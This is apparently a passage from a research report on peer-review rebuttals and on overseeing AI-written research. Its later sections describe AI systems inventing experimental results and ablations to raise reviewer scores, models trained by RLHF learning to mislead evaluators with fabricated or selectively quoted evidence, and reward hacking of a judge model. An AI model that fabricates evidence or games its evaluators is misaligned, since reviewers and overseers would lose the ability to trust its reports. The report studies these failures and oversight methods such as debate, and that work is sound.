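At ACL, scores were about as likely to fall as to rise, with 245 increases and 248 decreases. At ICLR 2022, increases outnumbered decreases thirteen to one. Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR's reviewers are more generous because the public can read their reviews. But ICLR also lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, which gives reviewers more reason to raise a score.

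A changed score often makes no difference to the decision. If a paper has scores of 3, 3, 5 and 5 and one reviewer moves from 5 to 6, its average rises from 4 to 4.25 and it still has almost no chance of acceptance. A paper with 8, 8, 8 and 6 would probably get in whatever the last reviewer did. A paper near the acceptance threshold whose average rises from 5.75 to 6 may even rank lower than before, because the average ICLR paper rose by more than that in 2025.

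At CHI, most score changes after rebuttal were too small to matter. CHI 2020's *The effect of rebuttals* reports that authors wrote 2,275 rebuttals, totalling about 1.8 million words, but only 183 papers had their mean score change by half a point or more on a five-point scale. The highest-scoring rejected paper had 3.62. After the rebuttal, 169 accepted papers rose above that score, but only eight of them had started below 3.

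Area chairs can accept a paper because its rebuttal was convincing even if no reviewer changed a score, so counts of score changes miss these cases. They can also ignore a raised score. As ICLR grew, its decisions had tended to follow average scores less closely, but Yang and colleagues found that the 2025 decisions followed scores more closely than this trend predicted. A raised score may therefore have counted for more than usual that year.

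The 6.6% figure for ACL covers all score changes, including those not caused by a rebuttal. In *Rebutting Rebuttals*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Dershowitz and Verma count 51 accepted papers whose scores had risen from a level where acceptance was in doubt, and 51 rejected papers that had at least an even chance before their scores fell. These 102 papers are 6.6% of the 1,545 total. Even when authors sent no rebuttal, 8% of reviews changed score.

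To isolate the effect of rebuttals, Dershowitz and Verma looked for accepted papers whose average score had risen, where no reviewer had lowered their score and no favourable review had arrived late. They also required at least one reviewer to have moved away from the group's original average, because a move towards it might just be conformity. Only 24 ACL papers met these criteria, and about a third of them would probably have been accepted anyway, so they conclude that rebuttals led to acceptance for about 1% of papers. A similar calculation for CHI 2020 gave 3.7%.

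The requirement that a reviewer move away from the average is probably too strict. The reviewer with the most to learn from a rebuttal is often the one who misread the paper and scored it much lower than the others did. If the authors clear up the mistake, that reviewer will move towards the average, and the requirement will exclude the case. This requirement removed 64 of the ACL papers that had met all the other conditions.

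The gap between changed scores and changed decisions could be much smaller in oversight of AI-produced research. If one person checks a result and no quota limits how many can pass, that person's change of mind can change the decision on its own. The 23% of ICLR reviews whose scores rose may then be a better guide to how much a reply can matter than the few per cent of decisions that changed at ACL and CHI.

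### Agreement within and between committees

Reviewers of the same paper agree more after the rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues averaged the differences between all pairs of scores given to the same paper. The average gap fell by 9% in 2025, from 1.46 points to 1.33, and by 10% in 2024. Scores also converge where they do not rise overall. Huang and colleagues calculated how often two reviewers of a paper both gave positive scores or both gave negative ones. The share rose from 62% to 69% at ICLR 2022 and from 62% to 70% at ACL 2018.

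The gap between reviewers' scores shrank by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for talks in 2025, but by only 6% for rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues infer that reviewers of strong papers influence one another more. But ICLR chose the talks after the scores had changed. A paper with three high scores and one low one is much more likely to get a talk if the low scorer raises their score, so the papers with talks were partly selected because their scores had converged.

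Closer agreement within a committee would make its verdicts more reliable only if another committee became more likely to reach the same verdicts. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested this in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the rebuttal and discussion, and 0.586 afterwards.

An invented example shows how reviewers within each committee can converge without bringing the committees closer together. On ICLR's scale, one committee gives a paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, and another gives it 1, 3, 3 and 5. After discussion, the first committee settles on 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the second on 3, 3, 3 and 3. The average gap between pairs of members drops from 2.5 points to 0.5 in the first committee and from 2 to 0 in the second. But the committees' average scores remain 5.75 and 3, so they are as far apart as before.

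If every reviewer moves 9% of the way towards their committee's average, the gaps between reviewers shrink by 9%, about as much as they did at ICLR. The average does not change, so its correlation with the other committee's average does not change either. The correlation at NeurIPS would have stayed at 0.575 even if every reviewer had moved all the way to their committee's average.

For committees to agree more, their averages have to move closer together. A rebuttal can bring them closer by correcting a mistake that only one committee made. If the reviewer who gave the paper a 1 had overlooked a table and raised the score to 5 after the authors pointed it out, the second committee's average would have risen from 3 to 4.

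Such corrections seem to have had little effect overall at NeurIPS, where the correlation between committees rose from 0.575 before rebuttal and discussion to 0.586 afterward. In the model used earlier to estimate how many reviews a panel needs, a correlation of 0.575 with three reviews per committee implies a noise variance of 2.22. Reaching 0.586 without any rebuttal or discussion would take 3.14 reviews, so the whole period increased agreement about as much as adding a seventh of a reviewer to each committee. Even this small gain is uncertain, because each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02.

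The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because some authors defended only the copy with the better scores. But a persuasive, false reply that convinced both sets of reviewers would have raised the correlation between their scores while making both verdicts worse.

The NIH grant panels described earlier showed the same split. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), cited by Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, found that grant reviewers disagreed much less after talking, but titled their paper *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*.

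### Whether the new scores were more accurate

Nobody recorded whether the changed scores at any of these conferences were more accurate than the originals. A score increase in the data could mean that a reviewer withdrew a mistaken objection or gave up on a valid one.

ICLR reviewers rate a paper's soundness separately from its overall score, and soundness is what someone deciding whether to rely on the research would most want to know about. In 2025, only 12% of reviewers who raised their overall score also changed their soundness score. The soundness scale is coarse, however, so a reviewer could have gained some confidence in the methods without moving up a step.

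The timing of score changes suggests that reviewers respond to more than the rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers changed many scores, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release. Few authors could have written a reply by then, but the reviewers could already read one another's reviews.

Converging in this way can reduce accuracy. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which people estimated simple facts, such as the population density of Switzerland, and then saw other people's answers. They moved towards a consensus and grew more confident, but the consensus was often less accurate than the average of separate guesses. Reviewing is different because another reviewer may have found a real error, which is a good reason to change a score.

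Conferences could do more to separate the influence of the authors' reply from that of the other reviews. Gao and colleagues suggest showing reviewers only the reply and leaving the area chair to weigh conflicting opinions. Reviewers would then not learn of an error that only a colleague had found, unless the authors mentioned it. Dershowitz and Verma would let reviewers see everything but require them to choose a reason for each score change from a list, which would at least show whether they were responding to the authors or to a colleague.

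Even with a recorded reason, someone would have to check whether the authors' answer was true. In the ICLR data, replies containing evidence are associated with higher scores, but GPT-4o classified the replies by their form and did not test the new experiments they described. An AI system can answer every objection with evidence of that form, whether or not the paper is sound. Measuring accuracy requires papers whose faults are known in advance, and Liu, Jecmen and colleagues created such a paper for a randomised trial of how reviewers respond to a correction.

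## A trial of whether reviewers change their minds enough

Most review scores stay the same after a rebuttal, and authors often complain that reviewers ignore good answers. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a first estimate. A reviewer who first gave a paper 4 might raise the score only to 5 after the authors' reply, even if they would have given it 7 had they read the paper and the reply together.

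A score that stays at 4 after a rebuttal could come from a reviewer anchored to their first judgment or from one who rightly thought the rebuttal was weak. Conference records cannot distinguish the two because they do not show what score similar reviewers would have given if they had seen the paper and the rebuttal's evidence together from the start. That comparison is hard to arrange because authors write a rebuttal to answer particular reviews, after reviewers have already judged the paper. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues got around this by inventing a paper whose correction they could prepare in advance.

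### The frozen figure

In the trial, 108 researchers each reviewed the paper during a 30-minute video call. All had published in computer science or a related field in the previous five years, and all but seven were PhD students. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Participants gave it an overall score from 1 to 10 and scored five criteria from 1 to 4, including "evaluation", which concerned how well the evidence supported the conclusions. Liu and colleagues told participants that the study was about how animations and other new media affect reviews.

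The paper's main result appeared in an animated figure. The control group of 54 reviewers saw the full animation, in which the tool improved the main measure from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw a single frozen frame, in which the measure reached only 2.23. The paper's text gave no numbers for this result, so it was consistent with both versions.

The review form asked for comments on any animated figures, and participants who had seen the frozen frame were expected to answer "N/A". The experimenter then pretended to be puzzled, secretly replaced the figure on the website and suggested reloading the page. Participants now saw the animation and could revise any part of their review. If they were anchored, their revised scores should be lower than the control group's.

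This design ruled out several other explanations for a difference between the groups. The correction was the same for everyone and improved the paper's main result, regardless of what they had criticised. Both groups ended up with the same paper, and no participant worked out that the study was about revising reviews.

The frozen figure also controlled for blame. In a real rebuttal, a reviewer may accept that the authors have fixed an error but still mark the paper down because they made it. In the scores, this penalty would be indistinguishable from anchoring. Participants had no reason to blame the authors for a figure that failed to load.

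Someone overseeing AI-produced research might want to keep that penalty. If an AI system corrects an error only after a reviewer finds it, the rest of the paper may deserve less trust, so the reviewer could reasonably score the paper lower than one that never had the error.

### What happened to the scores

| | Frozen figure, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Control group | A before correction | A after correction |
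|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.64 (p = 0.0096) | 0.49 (p = 0.61) |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.59 (p = 0.058) | 0.50 (p = 0.61) |

The effect size A is the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, with ties counting as half. If two control reviewers gave 6 and 7 and two others gave 5 and 6, the control score would be higher in three of the four possible pairs and equal in one, so A would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to give higher scores.

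Before the correction, the frozen figure had clearly lowered the evaluation scores, and there was weaker evidence that it had lowered the overall scores. Afterwards, Liu and colleagues could not detect a difference from the control group on either measure. The average evaluation score had risen slightly above the control group's, and the average overall score had closed three-quarters of the gap.

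That rise came from only 15 of the 54 reviewers, nine of whom changed their overall score by one point and six by two. Another 28 changed no score at all. A low rate of score changes, like those at conferences, is therefore not by itself evidence of stubbornness. Many reviewers may have felt that the stronger result was not worth a whole point.

### How much anchoring the trial could have missed

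The trial was too small to rule out substantial anchoring. Liu and colleagues had calculated that 100 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score. They based this on ICLR 2022, where the average variance among a paper's reviewers' scores was 1.53. Scores varied more in the trial, with a variance of 2.00 in the control group and 2.53 for the revised scores.

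With 54 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((2.00 + 2.53)/54), or 0.29 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be about two and a half times the standard error, or 0.72 points. Even with the ICLR variance, the same formula gives about 0.6 points, so the target of 0.25 points looks too optimistic.

The frozen figure had lowered the average initial overall score by only 0.52 points. If that was its true effect, a trial of this size would have missed anchoring nearly half the time even if no reviewer had changed their score. If reviewers had closed half the gap, the trial would have missed the remaining difference more than three-quarters of the time.

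The evaluation scores are more informative. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for A ran from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the original 0.64. Reviewers therefore responded to the new figure, but at the upper end of the interval, about two-thirds of the original effect would remain. For the overall score, the interval ran from 0.40 to 0.61 and included the original 0.59.

Liu and colleagues originally planned to compare only the average overall scores. They switched to A because the steps on a review scale may not be equal, and they added the evaluation score because the figure affected it most directly. The change made no difference to the conclusion, since the remaining gap of 0.13 points is less than half its standard error.

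Any anchoring may have been among the less confident reviewers. The 41 reviewers who rated their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 ended with an average of 6.00, the same as confident members of the control group. The 13 less confident reviewers averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for less confident members of the control group. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that confident reviewers are more stubborn.

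The setting may also have made it easier to change a score. An experimenter was on the call and had just asked for a revision, whereas conference reviewers can ignore a rebuttal. Participants had no colleagues watching, so they had less reason to defend their first opinion. But some said they could not tell whether even the larger improvement was important, which would have weakened their response to the correction. All of this comes from a single paper.

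### Scores from invented colleagues

Conference reviewers respond to one another as well as to the authors. Kargaran and colleagues note that area chairs often encourage reviewers to reach a consensus when their scores are far apart. The researchers had no comparison group of reviewers who had not seen the other reviews, so they could not tell how much of the convergence at ICLR came from reviewers influencing one another.

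Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues created such a comparison in *Social Influence among Experts*. They recruited 277 medical school faculty members to review 47 short research proposals. After giving a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these ranges and placed each one entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

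Reviewers changed their score in 47% of these reviews. In a control group of 30 reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again, nobody changed it. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and 87% were by one point. Reviewers were anonymous to one another and saw no arguments, so embarrassment or a good counterargument can't explain the changes.

Moving towards other experts' scores can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer gives a proposal 6, and three equally good reviewers independently give it an average of 3. The average of all four scores is 3.75, so a reviewer who moved only one point would be adjusting too little. But once reviewers adjust their scores towards each other's, the scores are no longer four independent opinions.

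Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs less often than everyone else. Yet a reviewer's citation record had almost no relation to how close their original score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores. When reviewers can see one another's scores, those who rarely change theirs have more influence, whether or not they are better judges.

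In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues added a second grant competition, for a total of 369 reviewers. Reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.75 points after seeing lower ones but raised them by only 0.43 after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism has more influence than praise, which could put risky proposals at a disadvantage.

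The limits of the scale may explain much of that difference, because a reviewer who has already given a high score has little room to raise it. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points to first scores of 4 to 6, which reviewers could move either way. Reviewers lowered those scores by 0.62 and raised them by 0.56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

However, reviewers changed very low scores less often than very high ones. In the first competition, they raised very low scores 24% of the time and lowered very high scores 64% of the time. Some of the low scorers may have found a serious fault, and seeing a range of higher scores would not give them a reason to disregard it.

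An AI review could influence reviewers in the same way as a colleague's review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey after AAAI's 2026 pilot, most reviewers said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation of the paper, while a minority said they had. People do not always notice what has influenced them, so a comparison with reviewers who had not seen the AI review would be stronger evidence.

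### Who speaks first

A trial at ICML 2020 found no sign that the first person to speak in a discussion sways the decision, an effect known as herding. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, selected 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed. For a random half, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers in every discussion kept the mix of participants similar across the two halves.

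Not everyone complied, but the requests had a large effect on who spoke first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. If herding were common, the first group should have had more acceptances, but the conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.104). The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in the first group to 1 point more, so any herding effect was probably small.

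This result is consistent with the grant experiment, because reviewers at ICML did influence one another. The spread of scores on each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. Reviewers who opened the discussion also moved towards the others, so scores converged on the middle regardless of who spoke first.

The two experiments varied different things. The grant reviewers learned that their colleagues apparently all disagreed with them in the same direction. ICML reviewers could already read one another's reviews before the discussion, so the first speaker's opinion was not new to them. The papers also had both supporters and critics, who influenced the others in opposite directions.

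In a 2020 preprint, Stelmakh and colleagues suggested two other reasons why herding might not occur: reviewing is analytical work, and reviewers form an opinion before they talk. Neither can be the whole explanation, because both were also true of the grant reviewers who moved towards invented scores.

Information may do more harm if it reaches reviewers before they have formed an opinion. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes another ICML trial, in which 134 junior reviewers each assessed one of 19 papers. Those told beforehand that the paper was a resubmission scored it almost one point lower out of ten. Stelmakh suggests withholding such information until reviewers have submitted their first reviews.

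Boudreau gives the figures behind Fogelholm and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that discussion does not make grant panels more reliable. Two Finnish panels assessed the same 65 proposals. Two members of each panel scored a proposal separately before the panel discussed it and agreed on a final score. Agreement between the panels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.23 for both the final scores and the averages of the two earlier scores. The two panels' final scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26% of proposals, compared with 14% for the averages.

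### True corrections and false ones

In the anchoring trial, reviewers received a plain correction that they had no reason to doubt. The results suggest that reviewers can accept good evidence after committing to a score. The results do not show that reviewers can resist a false but convincing reply, because a reviewer who believed every impressive new figure would have behaved the same way.

The better figure and the story about the technical fault were both made up. Participants had half an hour and no reason to suspect the experimenter, so they can hardly be blamed for believing both. The control group also believed the invented result, so the agreement between the two groups shows only that reviewers treated late evidence much like early evidence, not how well they could check it.

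Testing that ability would require a paper with a planted error and two replies, one that fixes the error and one that only appears to. Researchers could randomly assign each reviewer one of the replies and compare how much their scores rose. If both replies raised scores by 0.39 points, as the new figure did here, reviewers would have become more favourable but no more accurate. Anchoring would offer some protection against an AI system that argues persuasively for a false result, since a reviewer who adjusts too little to a true reply may also adjust too little to a false one.

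## AI systems that defend their own work

An AI system that writes a paper can also reply to the reviewers. In 2026, several research groups published tools for writing rebuttals, mainly to help human authors who have only a few days to respond. An AI author could use the same methods, but then there might be no person who knows what the experiments showed.

### Three systems for writing rebuttals

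*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) introduces RebuttalAgent, a language model trained to write persuasive replies to peer reviewers. It answers one review comment at a time, using the relevant passages of the paper. It first builds a profile of the reviewer, covering their overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise. It then uses the profile to plan a strategy before writing the reply.

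He and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it on 70,000 examples written by larger models. In a second stage, the model wrote several replies to each comment, and a copy of it from the end of the first stage scored the reasoning and the reply's persuasiveness, clarity and correct use of evidence. Training then made high-scoring replies more likely. The reward for using evidence correctly therefore depended on the model's own judgment.

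To test the system, He and colleagues trained a separate judge model, Rebuttal-RM, to score replies from 0 to 10 for attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. They trained it partly on real authors' replies, treating a reply as high quality if the reviewer had later raised the paper's score. The judge also received the relevant passages from the paper, so it could mark down a reply that contradicted the paper, but none of its four scores measures whether a reply is true.

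This judge gave RebuttalAgent an average of 9.42, OpenAI's o3 9.21, and Qwen3-8B without the extra training 7.96. Three experienced AI researchers then rated replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written them. They gave RebuttalAgent 9.57, o3 9.26 and Qwen3-8B 8.50. Since o3 is much better than an eight-billion-parameter model at most technical tasks, the raters probably preferred replies from a system that understood the papers less well.

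*Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tying replies to evidence. Its system, also named RebuttalAgent, is called Paper2Rebuttal here to avoid confusion. The system splits the reviews into separate concerns and checks that it has not missed any. For each concern, it retrieves the exact wording of the relevant parts of the submitted paper and searches the literature if the paper cannot settle the point. It then writes a plan, which the submitting authors can correct before it drafts the reply. If a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the system adds it to a to-do list and leaves a placeholder for the result.

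Ma and colleagues tested four language models with and without their method, on reviews of 20 ICLR papers. One of the four, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored all the replies, including its own, from 0 to 5 on nine qualities such as coverage, evidence and tone. Specificity improved most, by 0.72 to 1.33 points depending on the model. The score for evidence rose by only 0.09 to 0.39 points and was the lowest of the nine for every model, with or without the method. The main tests involved no humans, so they did not measure how often authors would notice a bad plan.

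*Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that relies more on the author. The tool drafts a reply to each part of a review. If the author disagrees with a draft, the tool shows its analysis one step at a time: whether the criticism is valid, what kind of mistake the reviewer made, and whether to concede, clarify or refute. The author can correct each step before the tool writes a new reply.

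Of the three groups, only Khatri and Patwardhan scored factual correctness separately. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2024 model, to write the replies.

| How the model wrote the reply | Factual correctness | Refuting criticism where the real authors did |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole review at once | 45% | 12% |
| To one part of the review at a time | 58% | 29% |
| After its own analysis of each criticism | 62% | 29% |
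| After receiving the correct analysis | 74% | 76% |

A language model scored each reply by comparing it with the real authors' reply, which Khatri and Patwardhan assumed to be correct. A system that repeated an author's mistake would therefore get credit for it. The last row is meant to show the benefit of an author's guidance, but no author took part. Instead, the model writing the replies received the correct labels, and the labels for how to respond came from the authors' real replies. Those labels showed which criticisms the authors had refuted, which made it much easier for the model to refute the right ones.

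Without that help, the model was poor at judging whether a criticism was valid, with an F1 score of 0.53 on a yes-or-no question, even though it could write a defence against the criticism. All these figures come from four papers, whose reviews had 185 parts. Six researchers who tried the tool for Khatri and Patwardhan rated the accuracy of its replies at 3.92 out of 5.

Paper2Rebuttal and Defend assume that the author knows the facts and will correct the system. That safeguard is much weaker if the author is an AI system and the person responsible for the paper has not followed the research.

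### Invented results and broken promises

Ma and colleagues report that models trained to turn reviews directly into replies often invent experimental results. When reviewers ask for a comparison, real authors often run it and report the numbers, so a model that imitates them learns to report numbers without running anything. To avoid teaching RebuttalAgent to do this, He and colleagues left comments that required new experiments out of its training. The training therefore did not prepare the system for some of the most important criticisms a reviewer can make.

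*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes the same problem in a system that writes whole papers. An AI reviewer would complain that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. The AI writer often invented some, and the review score rose. The reviewer received only the text of the paper, so it could not compare the claims with the real results.

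Telling the writer not to invent data was not enough. Giving the writer a clear, detailed record of the experiments the system had run also helped, but some finished papers still described experiments that were never run. These were secondary analyses rather than main results, and a human reviewer could easily miss them without comparing the paper with the experiment files.

More recent evidence is somewhat better. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a lead agent had instructions to double-check the work of the agents under it. Those agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught each instance before it reached the final papers. The human researchers who examined the work found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted data to make a result look better. The agents had started with more marketable claims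 and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two case studies cannot establish how often such checks fail, but the lead agent's success suggests that invented results are easier to catch while the research is under way than in the finished paper.

An AI system can also answer a request for evidence by running an experiment. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) concluded that rebuttal systems generally could not do this. But *ScientistTwo* (September 2026) describes a research system whose rebuttal agent runs further experiments during a simulated peer review and uses the findings to improve the draft.

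Even with real results, an AI system could mislead a reviewer by choosing which ones to report. Suppose it tests 20 variations of a method, none of which makes any real difference. The chance that at least one appears statistically significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If its reply to the reviewer mentions only that one, every number in the reply may be accurate, but the reviewer would have to know about the other 19 to see the problem.

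Authors can also promise later changes, which reviewers cannot check before the decision. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used language models to compare authors' replies with the final papers at ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024. About 25% of the promised changes were missing, and experiments were among the most common omissions. Kong and colleagues report an average of 11.8 promises per ICLR paper, so about three per paper went unfulfilled.

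Training could make this worse. The constructiveness score that He and colleagues used rewards a commitment to improve the paper, so a promise can raise the score whether or not anyone keeps it. An AI system can make as many promises as reviewers ask for with almost no effort.

### Why training for approval can reward persuasion

Suppose that a share c of an AI system's answers are correct, and that a reviewer approves a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of all answers that the reviewer approves is

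approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Training an AI system for reviewer approval can make more of its answers correct or make its wrong answers more convincing. If half of its answers are correct, and the reviewer approves 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the reviewer approves 60% of answers overall. Raising the share of correct answers by ten percentage points increases overall approval by four points, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers by ten points increases it by five. If both changes were equally easy to learn, training would favour making wrong answers more convincing.

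The incentive gets worse as f rises. When f is 65%, another ten points of correctness would increase approval by only 1.5 points, because the reviewer already approves most of the wrong answers. Approval also becomes less informative, since the probability that an approved answer is correct falls from 67% to 55% even though the system is right as often as before.

He and colleagues trained another version of RebuttalAgent directly on the scores of the judge model, Rebuttal-RM. Its average score from that judge rose slightly, from 9.42 to 9.45, but human raters gave it an average of only 8.96, compared with 9.57 for the standard version. Rebuttal-RM had agreed with human ratings more closely than any other model they tested, yet training on its scores raised them without improving what they were supposed to measure. The human ratings are themselves only a substitute for correctness, so training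 on them could cause the same problem.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human approval, though in practice an automatic score that imitates human ratings usually replaces people during training. Wen and colleagues compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after RLHF, using tasks with known correct answers.

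In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes with the text to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read one in that time. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

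Wen and colleagues scored answers to the text questions automatically in two ways. One score was modeled on people's judgments of arguments in this task, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model if its code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Text questions, task-specific score | Text questions, general score | Programming |
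|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the model's answers, but evaluators approved more of them. With the task-specific score, evaluators did worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes on the text questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not become lazier.

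As in a bad rebuttal, the model invented or selectively quoted evidence on the text questions, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its answers improved and it misled people far less often. The training method alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, and the flawed reward seems to have been responsible.

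Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training setup, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer, by GPT-4o's assessment, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. The model that supplied the reward received none of the text, so it could not check whether answers were correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

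Chandna and colleagues retrained a model on the text questions with the general score, this time with the full text. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy was barely better than guessing. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain a model in the other two settings.

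This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but people in the experiment did approve more wrong answers. The faults also make the experiment relevant to rebuttals, because a system asked for an experiment it cannot run is in much the same position as a model asked about a text it cannot see. If the reward depends on a judge who cannot check the answer either, the system can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

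*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but misleading language became more common. On political questions, the largest increase was about 10%, for vague, evasive wording, and the smallest was about 4%, for unverified claims and for true statements that give a false impression. These increases are modest and concern everyday assistance rather than scientific argument.

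None of these three experiments measured how often a persuasive but false rebuttal would make an expert withdraw a valid technical criticism. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not experts reviewing research, and they judged single answers rather than replies to their own criticism. The experienced researchers in the study by He and colleagues rated rebuttals, but were not asked to separate true replies from false ones. The reviewers in the anchoring trial had no reason to doubt the new figure. Giving the decision to an AI reviewer would not remove the risk, because *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers give way to confident rebuttals that contain no evidence.

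### Debate between two AI systems

Persuasive skill may do less harm if someone equally skilled argues the other side. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Khan and colleagues tested this setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of long texts as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could read the text and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

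Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. All their judges were language models. On every task, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single AI adviser that had been assigned the right or wrong answer at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on the other tasks.

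In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested human judges on disputed claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people already had strong opinions. The judges were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one.

These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because a lone author faces no opponent who can expose a false claim. Suppose a reviewer asks whether an improvement holds up across repeated runs, and an AI author replies that five runs gave similar results. The reviewer has only the author's word. An opponent with access to the experiment's records could point out that they contain a single run, and the reviewer would need to check only that fact. Making the claim would then be more likely to hurt the author than help.

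This works only if the opponent can see the same material as the author. An opponent with only the paper could ask whether the five runs took place, but any reviewer could do that. The AI author must also be unable to alter the records, because otherwise it could invent the missing runs there too.

Equal access is not enough if both systems have the same blind spots, as two copies of one model might. An opponent rewarded for winning may also raise persuasive but false objections. In most of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers, one of them correct, whereas a paper may contain several errors or none. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on aids for human evaluators, including debate, had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

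## AI reviewers compared with human experts

Planted errors test whether an AI reviewer can find known faults, but most criticism in a real review is about problems, such as a weak comparison or a doubtful assumption, that have no answer key. Two studies in 2026 therefore had judges assess the reviews themselves. The studies reached different conclusions about whether AI reviewers can replace people.

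### Scientists' ratings of individual criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The journals had published the original reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts, so AI reviewers could read the same version as the original reviewers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the papers as agents that could run programs, search the web and open the supplementary files and code.

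Forty-five scientists from the papers' subfields then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those rated above 0. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. In the table, a criticism passes all three tests only if it was correct, had enough evidence, and was rated 2 for significance.

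| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
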